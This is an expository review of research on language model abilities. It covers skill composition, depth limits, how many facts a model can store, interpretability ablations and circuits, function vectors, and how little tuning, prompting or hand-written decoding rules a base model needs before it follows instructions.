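Many requests call for several skills at once. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations to work out who "they" are. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that competence at such combinations follows from lower loss. They assume that:

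- Each piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list.
- Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model understands the piece.
- The model's error on these questions closely follows its excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what the unpredictability of language makes unavoidable.

By the Chinchilla study's formula, excess loss roughly halves when parameters and training tokens both increase tenfold. Arora and Goyal conclude that the larger model is then at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. The argument runs as follows:

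1. Suppose the smaller model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and the larger one on 5%.
2. Join the texts at random in twos. At most 10% of the joined texts now contain a mistake by the larger model.
3. Each joined text requires 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs.
4. Pairs of skills are now in the position that single skills were in before, with k to a text and mistakes in 10% of texts. A theorem about random graphs limits how many skills can have a high share of mistakes, and it gives the same limit for the pairs.

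A second increase of about 100-fold in training compute extends this ability to groups of four skills, and a third extends it to groups of eight. 10,000 skills can form about 10^27 groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so the model would have to handle combinations it had never seen.

The weakest assumption is probably that skills mix at random, since skills from the same subject tend to occur together. The theory also assumes the fall in loss without explaining it, and its guarantee covers only text like the training text.

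*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on chatbots. The test picks k skills at random from a list of 101, plus one of 100 topics, and asks for a text on that topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. One request was for two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q". GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the best of three attempts earned full marks. It uses a version of the grading that gives no credit for a skill if the answer mentions it by name.

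| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 13 | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 25 | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| Falcon 180B | 20 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 |

Within the LLaMA-2 family, larger models combined two skills more often, as the theory predicts. Falcon did slightly worse than a LLaMA-2 model less than half its size, so parameter count alone did not determine performance across families. Counting only full marks also exaggerates the gaps, as exact matching does in arithmetic. With partial credit, the share of points earned for skills on three-skill requests rose gradually across the three LLaMA-2 models, from 23% to 33% to 43%. Scores also depended on the grader. Under the more lenient rules, LLaMA-2 70B gave LLaMA-2 7B full marks on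 a third of the three-skill requests, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on none.

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, then asked whether small models could learn to combine skills after pretraining. They had GPT-4 write texts that showed one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and tuned two small chat models on them. As a control, they tuned the same models on the single-skill texts alone. These are the percentages of full marks on the whole list of skills:

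| Model | Tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | none | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | single skills | 27 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | one to three skills | 65 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 35 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | single skills | 45 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | one to three skills | 85 | 54 | 19 | 4 |

LLaMA-2 13B scored 24% on two skills here and 13% in the earlier test, so small differences between the tables mean little. Tuning had a much larger effect than this 11-point gap, bringing a 7-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4's earlier score on three skills, though not on five.

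The control shows that combining skills is partly a separate ability. After tuning on single skills, LLaMA-2 13B succeeded on one skill 88% of the time. If success on each skill were independent, it would have succeeded on about 77% of pairs, but it succeeded on 27%.

The combined texts used only literary and rhetorical skills, but success at combining three skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, still rose from 4% to 37% for LLaMA-2 and from 8% to 49% for Mistral. The models had seen these other skills only one at a time. This result goes beyond the theory, which covers only combinations of the size and kind found in training. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the tuning with other seeds, but a second grading model, Claude 3 Opus, found similar gains.

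Pretraining size therefore limits how well a model combines skills only if the model isn't trained to combine them. The content of the training examples mattered more than their number. LLaMA-2 handled 11% of four-skill requests after fine-tuning on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, but 1% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. Arora and Goyal likewise predict that, at equal loss, a model learns more from text that requires more skills. This seems to be a reason to avoid simplified text, though a small model may be unable to reach the same loss on more complex text.

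### Layers and sequential steps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it writes the next token. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) proves this for a small case. Given "a = x, b = y, a =", the model should answer "x", the kind of look-up that induction heads perform. On a set of four such prompts, a model with one layer can get at most three right, however many attention heads it has, while two layers are enough for all four.

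Longer chains of reasoning seem to need more layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives evidence of this for questions that require a model to follow several relations in turn, although nobody had proved a minimum number of layers for that exact task. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies problems such as whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers can solve this problem for inputs of every length. A model can solve it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the length adds only a constant number of layers.

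A model can be made deeper without adding parameters by running the same few layers several times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tested such models. On simple reasoning tasks, they did about as well as ordinary models with the same total depth and several times the parameters, but they were worse at memorising.

Writing out intermediate steps is another way around the limit, because the model can read its own earlier output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that this adds substantial computational power when the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length, but little when it grows only logarithmically. This may be how a 40-million-parameter model in the 2022 survey could do 8-digit addition once it wrote out the steps. The depth argument therefore links model size, and specifically the number of layers, only to sequential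 reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

These proofs concern what a model could do with ideal parameters, but trained models may not use their layers that way. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work in which later layers contributed much less than early ones, with no evidence that they combined partial results on multi-step questions.

### Room for facts

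A model has to store each unrelated fact separately, since it cannot work out one country's capital from another's. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured this capacity with controlled sets of facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not change the limit, so moderate compression saves memory without reducing how many facts a model can store.

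At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Gemma 3 270M could hold about 540 million bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites a study which calculated that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

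All of these are estimates of what a model can store under favourable conditions. A model trained on ordinary text may retain less, particularly of rare facts, if training on other text undoes what it has learned. But extra training cannot raise the limit, so factual recall is the ability most closely tied to parameter count. The limit matters much less for grammar, where one rule applies to millions of sentences, or for questions about a document in the prompt.

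## Separating abilities inside a trained model

If grammar, knowledge of tasks and instruction following rely on different parts of a model, a developer might be able to reproduce one without the others.

Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring how well a model thinks from how well it uses language, or the reverse. A model that reasons badly may still have an excellent command of English. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "The meaning of life is" with grammatical sentences that made little sense, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave grammatical and sensible answers. They argue that models had learned much of English grammar by about the scale of GPT-2, while knowledge and reasoning improved less consistently with scale.

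Brain scans and studies of stroke patients provide evidence that people process language separately from other kinds of thought. Based on this, Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model that uses language as people do may need its own specialised mechanisms for grammar, whether developers build them in or training produces them.

The order in which a model learns abilities is weak evidence that they rely on separate mechanisms, because grammar could be easier for a single mechanism to learn. Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity and observing which abilities get worse.

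### Disabling language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. At each layer, a transformer represents a token as a list of numbers, and the team treated each position in each layer's list as a unit. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has 131,072 units. The team gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence", then ranked the units by how consistently they were more active for the sentences.

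Disabling part of a model to see what it loses is called ablation. In ten models of up to 13 billion parameters, the team disabled between 0.125% and 1% of the units, starting with the most language-selective. As a control, it disabled equal numbers of units chosen at random from the rest, with three random choices per model. The tests were BLiMP, another grammar test called SyntaxGym, and GLUE, a set of broader language tasks. These are the average scores over the ten models:

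| Units disabled | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| 0.125%, language-selective | 62.8 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 1%, language-selective | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| 1%, random | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

Random guessing scores 50% on BLiMP, so ablating 1% of units removed most of the models' above-chance accuracy. The smallest ablation lowered Gemma-2B's BLiMP score by 25 points but LLaMA-2-13B's by only about three.

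The units are important, but disabling them did much more than remove grammar. With them disabled, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task set in words. A person who has lost language can still do arithmetic, but this experiment found no equivalent in models.

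The method worked less well for other abilities. The team looked for reasoning units by comparing activity on hard and easy sums. Disabling the top 1% of these units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's average on multiple-choice mathematics from 40.3% to 32.1%, while disabling random units did no harm. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, disabling either reasoning units or random units lowered the average by about nine points. Results for units involved in understanding other people's beliefs were also inconsistent.

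Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to ablating units by setting them to zero. Units are rarely zero in normal use, so later layers then receive input unlike anything they received in training. A few units also have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding those values can ruin a model. The search for language units may have selected some of these large-valued units, which a small random sample would mostly miss.

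Ranking units by the consistency of a difference, rather than its raw size, reduces this risk but does not remove it. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or code, which supports a link with language but does not show that losing language caused all the damage.

### Comparing the parts that tasks use

Hanna and colleagues looked instead for circuits, meaning the smallest sets of internal connections that can perform a task. For agreement between subject and verb, the procedure was roughly as follows:

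1. Give the model "The keys on the cabinet" and measure how strongly it prefers plural verbs such as "are" to singular ones such as "is".
2. Give it "The key on the cabinet" and save its internal activity.
3. Return to the first prompt, but replace the activity on every connection outside the proposed circuit with the saved activity.
4. Find the smallest circuit that keeps at least 85% of the original preference.

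The share a circuit keeps is

(preference with the circuit − preference on the altered prompt) / (full preference − preference on the altered prompt)

This avoids zeros and tests whether the chosen parts are enough for the task and whether the model needs them. In five base models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, the team found circuits for five formal tasks, such as agreement and plurals of invented words, and five functional ones, such as naming capitals and tracking objects in boxes. The average circuit contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

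Formal circuits shared few connections with each other, and only slightly more than they shared with functional circuits, which is evidence against grammar having a system of its own. Of all the connections in either of two circuits, the median share found in both was 15% for two formal tasks and 11% for a formal and a functional task. Yet when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, circuits did better if the two tasks were both formal or both functional. A few shared connections may therefore account for much of a circuit's performance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found more sharing within narrower areas of grammar.

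Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a clearer division in a larger experiment, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which used 46 tasks and six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons caused the model's answers to differ. (Neurons here are units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time.) The most important 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

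They then replaced the activity of the neurons important to one task with activity from the other problem in the pair, and measured the effect on every other task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the disabled neurons | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
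| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues read the models' output and found that disabling language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact. Disabling physical reasoning neurons produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the two abilities rely on separate parts of the model than fluent nonsense from a small model, which could mean only that reasoning is harder than writing fluently.

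This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models without their language units could do nothing. The way each team chose its units may explain the difference. Comparing sentences against invented words can pick out anything a model needs to read. Comparing "the key is" with "the keys are" picks out neurons that make a particular grammatical distinction, and a model can still understand an arithmetic problem without them. Setting units to zero is a less likely explanation, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they set neurons to zero.

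They also examined GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons for language were distinct from those for the other domains, but its neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not distinct from each other. A division between grammar and other abilities therefore does not require a very large model. Divisions between kinds of reasoning may require a model that can do the tasks, since a model that cannot solve a problem has no working mechanism for it. The experiment did not include instruction following, so it does not show whether that ability has its own neurons.

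Damage can also separate abilities within language. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for ablations that make a model's output resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. It tested 22 combinations of a model and a storytelling or explaining task. In 15 of them it found ablations that broke the model's grammar, as in Broca's aphasia, and in 17 it found ablations that left the text fluent but incoherent, as in Wernicke's aphasia. A classifier trained to recognise such speech guided the search, so the result shows that these patterns of damage are possible, but not that models have two natural parts that correspond to them.

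### Brain match during training

In a follow-up, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), some of the researchers who located the language units examined when brain-like processing develops. They tested 34 checkpoints of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint text that volunteers had read or heard during brain recordings, then used a statistical model to predict activity in the volunteers' language areas from the activity of 128 language-selective units. They checked the predictions on stories or topics not used to fit the statistical model.

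The brain match hardly changed over the first 128 million training tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off, with similar timing in models of very different sizes. Scores on the grammar tests BLiMP and SyntaxGym levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, while scores on knowledge and reasoning kept improving through the 300-billion-token run. The brain match followed the grammar scores significantly more closely than the knowledge and reasoning scores. When the team used the same number of units from every model, parameter count did not reliably predict the match.

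This fits the view that the brain's language network handles grammar more than knowledge. But any two measures that rise early and then flatten will correlate, and other changes, including the formation of induction heads, can occur in the same few billion tokens. Untrained models also matched the brain data about half as well as trained ones, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to the way transformers combine information from several words even before they learn any grammar. For someone building a small model, the schedule is more useful than the comparison with brains, because it suggests that a model can learn much of the grammar these tests cover from only a few billion tokens of ordinary text.

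### Vectors that stand for a task

A model also has to work out what task a prompt calls for. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry this information in a form that researchers can extract and move to another prompt. Suppose the task is to give opposites, and the prompt contains "hot, cold; tall, short; big,". The method works like this:

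1. Give the model many prompts for the same task, and average each head's output at the last token before the answer.
2. Scramble the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Insert one head's average output, measure how much the correct answer gains in probability, and repeat for the other heads.
3. Add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.
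4. Add this vector to the model's activity while it reads a new word with no examples, and check whether it gives the opposite.

The vectors triggered their tasks in prompts without examples and in ordinary text, most strongly in the middle layers. They often contained information about the range of likely answers, but that information alone was not enough to recreate a vector. Adding two vectors sometimes triggered a more complex task that combined their two tasks. Other researchers found similar vectors at about the same time, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes.

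The choice of task is thus partly separate from the input. A function vector presumably selects an ability the model already has, since a vector for translation into French would be of little use in a model that had learned no French. Some tuning methods similarly train a constant vector to add to a model's activity.

A related vector selects a fact from the prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and recorded how their internal state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gave a vector that meant roughly "the second fact". Zhou then added such vectors to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. When the question was about the first person, adding the "second fact" vector could make the model answer with the second person's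 food.

This worked in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The method transferred in models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, but larger models did not always do better, as Gemma-3-4B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B shows. In two-subject sentences such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple", the models' states followed the order of the facts, not the order of the names.

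### In-context learning as an explanation of emergence

If examples can activate abilities that a model already has, some apparently emergent abilities may depend on a general skill at using prompts. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed that these abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. They tested 18 models on 22 tasks by prompting them, without changing their internals. The models had 60 million to 175 billion parameters and came from families including GPT and T5.

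Lu and colleagues tested base models on prompts with no solved examples, to exclude in-context learning. Most of the tasks that earlier work had called emergent no longer showed a jump in performance with model size. The exceptions mainly required grammar or recalling facts. Without examples, instruction-tuned models did better than base models, but Lu and colleagues did not count this as evidence of separate reasoning abilities. They argued that tuning lets a model use an instruction much as it would use examples. In support, they found that tuned models without examples tended to succeed on the same tasks as base models with examples.

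The test of base models has a serious weakness, because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it, even when it could have answered. Snell and colleagues' finetuning experiments showed that whether a model fails can depend heavily on how it was prepared. Removing the examples therefore removes a cue to answer as well as the chance to learn from them.

The overlap between tuned models and prompted base models is also indirect evidence. Both might succeed on the same tasks because those tasks are easier. Todd and colleagues' function vectors show how examples can specify a task, but not that written instructions activate the same heads. A direct test would extract one vector from examples and another from instructions, then compare their effects.

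Even if Lu and colleagues are right, size may still matter. Larger models often make better use of examples, so the explanation partly replaces many separate thresholds with one, the point at which in-context learning becomes good enough. It also predicts that a small model with good grammar, the relevant facts and a strong ability to use its prompt should be able to do many of these tasks without a separate mechanism for each.

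### What tuning changes inside a model

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show whether tuning builds something new. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, also from 2023, Wu, Yao and colleagues made this comparison by estimating how much each word of a prompt influenced each word of the response. After tuning, the instruction words had more influence, and they kept it as the response went on.

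Wu and colleagues also found that attention heads in the tuned models represented more relationships between instruction verbs, such as "write" or "summarise", and other words. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, existing knowledge shifted towards tasks that users commonly request. These changes suggest that tuning mostly redirects what the model learned in pretraining. But the evidence is largely correlational, so the changes in attention may accompany better instruction following without causing it.

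Other comparisons also find similar structure in base and tuned models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language-selective units were distributed similarly across layers before and after tuning. Zhou examined 14 base and tuned models, and in all of them, reversing the order of the facts reversed the direction of the internal change between two questions. This effect does not require tuning, though tuning may strengthen it in some models, since it was weakest in the base version of Gemma-3-4B.

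Zhou also tested pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Early in training, the model's states depended on the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens, they depended on which fact the question was about, although the model could not yet answer reliably. The ability to find the relevant part of the prompt therefore develops during pretraining, before the behaviour that depends on it. This ability is only one part of following an instruction such as a request for three bullet points, and none of these comparisons isolates a complete mechanism for instruction following.

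### Why a small effect can mislead

When researchers disable part of a model, other parts often appear to compensate, so a small loss of performance does not show that the disabled part was unused. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this effect in four tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict.

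Instead of only switching these core neurons off, the team varied the strength of their signal, λ. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the information that distinguishes true from false, and −1 reverses it. Between those limits, the contribution of a later part of the model followed a nearly straight line:

contribution to the correct verdict = a + g × λ

Here a is the part's contribution when λ is 0, and g is how strongly it responds to the core signal. If g is negative, the part is a counterweight, which opposes the signal even in the intact model. For example, if the core neurons add 10 points to the correct verdict and a counterweight subtracts 3, the total is 7. Removing the core signal also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the total falls by only 7. The ablation then understates the core's direct contribution of 10, even though no other part has become active to compensate.

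Of the 81 later parts that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team had selected parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ among other parts. Base versions of the models responded the same way, so instruction tuning did not create the counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this mechanism explains apparent self-repair in general. Their evidence is good for true-or-false verdicts and for one well-studied circuit in GPT-2, but they have not tested grammar or instruction following.

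The result also depends on which parts of the model are disabled. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models. Disabling the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but when the English neurons were disabled, the difference in harm between the two languages was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17. This asymmetry reversed when the neurons' importance was measured another way. Under both measures, though, most models had some neurons specific to a language.

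## How much must be added to make a model follow instructions

Comparisons of base and tuned models suggest that tuning mostly redirects what a model learned in pretraining. If so, a small addition should be enough to make a base model follow instructions. Since 2023, researchers have tried smaller and smaller additions, from a thousand examples down to a short prompt or a few hand-written rules.

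### A thousand examples

Tuning FLAN in 2021 took about 246 million tokens. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens, to test what it called the superficial alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

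The team took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for fiction, and 50 examples from an existing instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves. The requests varied widely, but the team chose and edited the answers to sound like one helpful assistant. They then tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set.

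Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the request. LIMA also met 16 of 20 requests that had no similar example in its tuning data, so it was not just copying formats from its examples.

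To see what mattered in the data, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point, and more varied requests also helped. Using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference. But the smaller model needed at least 2,000 examples for stable training, a first hint that less capable models may need more.

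The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the team chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations and tuned it again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Such a large improvement from so few examples supports the hypothesis, although the team held only ten test conversations with each version.

### A prompt with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words:

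1. Have the tuned model answer a request, always writing the token it rates most probable.
2. At each token, give the base model the same request and the answer so far.
3. Record where the tuned model's choice ranks among the base model's predictions.

Over 1,000 requests, Llama-2-7B and its chat version ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time. The chat version's top token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were often words that set style or expressed caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember". The two models also differed less as an answer went on.

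These percentages understate the effect of tuning, because the base model always continues an answer the tuned model began. A few different words at the start can decide whether the text becomes an answer. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could be very hard to find.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before each request. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three fixed examples, whose answers engage with the question, often list points, and end with a short summary. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table shows the averages.

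| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Safety accounts for a large part of the gain. For Llama-2-7B it rose from 1.57 to 4.29, while helpfulness rose from 3.05 to 4.22.

URIAL did less well on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to their developers' tuned versions, and the tuned version had the higher average every time. The gap was 0.1 points for Llama-2-70B but 2.1 for Llama-3-8B. Much of the gap came from the second turn, which the URIAL examples do not cover. Adding two-turn examples to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's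 second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned version.

Part of URIAL's success also came from the decoding settings rather than the prompt. Lin and colleagues had the base models always pick the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Such settings greatly affected the base model's score but hardly changed the tuned version's.

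Zhao and colleagues also took the three examples apart. These are the first-turn scores of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to a different kind of request | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as questions paired with their answers. The model seems to need to see what a good answer looks like more than how answers relate to questions. But pairing questions with the wrong answers made results considerably worse, so the model does use the pairing when there is one.

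Prompting and tuning Mistral-7B with the same high-quality examples produced similar first-turn scores up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, tuning kept improving the model while prompting did not. Llama-3.1-8B did best with 20 to 30 examples in its prompt, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match that score.

### Answers without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues found that answers alone are also nearly enough for tuning. In response tuning, they removed the instruction from every example and minimised

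−(1/k) × Σ log p(response | nothing)

A model trained this way might be given a tiramisu recipe but never a request for one. The training makes good responses more likely in general, but gives no information about which instruction each response answers.

They used LIMA's 1,030 examples, including the conversations, and compared each model with a version of the same base model tuned on the complete examples. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 43.3%, compared with 2.4% for the base model.

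Llama-2 might have learned the connection from instruction data in its pretraining, so the team repeated the experiment with the early 2024 OLMo model, whose pretraining included no deliberate instruction data. The response-tuned OLMo won 43.7% of comparisons, and its base model won 4.7%. The effect therefore doesn't require deliberate instruction data in pretraining, though ordinary web text also contains many questions followed by answers.

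Two other explanations failed. A little under 10% of the LIMA responses begin by restating the request, which could reveal the instruction. Removing most of these restatements left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%. The markers around each turn also contained the words "user" and "assistant", but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama-2's win rate only to 41.8%.

To find out whether base models already connect instructions with responses, the team used a ranking test. They took two instructions with their responses and checked whether

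p(right response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

The base Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than the wrong one 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%. Base models thus rank the right response above the wrong one about as often as tuned models do, but they give even more probability to other text, such as a further request. Response tuning makes responses as a whole more probable, and the existing ranking then favours a suitable one.

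A model can often pass the test by matching topics, since a response that mentions mascarpone obviously belongs with an instruction about tiramisu. Passing does not show that a base model can tell a response with exactly three bullet points from one with four.

### Tuning on poems, sums and chess

Next, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the base models on a single narrow task, so most of the training responses were unsuitable for ordinary requests. In the poetry set, for example, each of the 571 instructions gave a poem's title, and the response was the poem. The table shows these models' win rates against the models tuned on LIMA.

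| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model tuned on poems gave an ordinary prose answer when asked how US states got their names. The model tuned on maths problems also answered most requests normally, but it often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. It wrote in the full style of those examples only when a request resembled a maths problem. The model tuned on chess replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect it did so because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

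They call the effect implicit instruction tuning, since none of these datasets was meant to teach general instruction following. As a rough guide, they take a win rate above 10% to indicate reasonable responses. The narrow datasets still worked much less well than response tuning, so the kind of answer in the training data matters. The results also show that a model tuned for one job may act as a general chatbot when it gets an unexpected request, so its developer should test it as one.

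### Three hand-written rules

The smallest change in these experiments involved no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote rules that give each possible next token a score, then combined them with the base model's predictions:

new probability ∝ base model's probability × e^score

A token's score is the sum of three parts:

1. **Ending the response.** The token that ends the text gets 15 × i / 250 at position i, up to position 250. By the 50th token this score is 3, which makes ending about 20 times more likely relative to a token with no score.
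2. **Fixed changes to 15 tokens.** The left angle bracket, for instance, gets −4, because base models tend to repeat the markers that separate turns. The rule also changes words such as "I" and "should", which often begin an unnecessary refusal.
3. **Repetition.** Every token already in the response gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about 22%.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, about as many as it did after training on maths problems. Without the first rule it won 10.4%, without the second 16.3%, and without the third 14.3%.

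None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the connection between request and answer must come from the base model. But the rules do reflect human knowledge of how base models go wrong, because the researchers chose the tokens and scores by hand, using a separate set of requests. The answers were often coherent but not good. In a blog post about the work, Hewitt and colleagues say that tuned models probably don't learn these particular rules, but that the rules prove a simple change can be enough.

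### The length of the shortest program

A prompt, a set of examples and a change to the parameters are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure all of them in bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model with parameters θ, the complexity is

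C(task, score | θ) = shortest length of any program that uses θ and reaches at least that score

The program's length includes its code and any prompt, examples or new parameters stored in it, but not the pretrained model or standard software libraries. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough to score highly once it can use a pretrained model.

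No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the team searched for short ones in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt and puts it before each request, as URIAL does.
- **Data.** The program stores compressed examples and tunes the model on them before it answers anything.
- **Parameters.** The program stores a small set of extra parameters and adds them to the model.

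The model itself compresses the prompts and stored examples, so text to which it assigns high probability takes up few bits. Prompts generally gave the best scores among the shortest programs, stored examples among programs of medium length, and extra parameters among the longest. Each length is an upper limit, since a shorter program might reach the same score.

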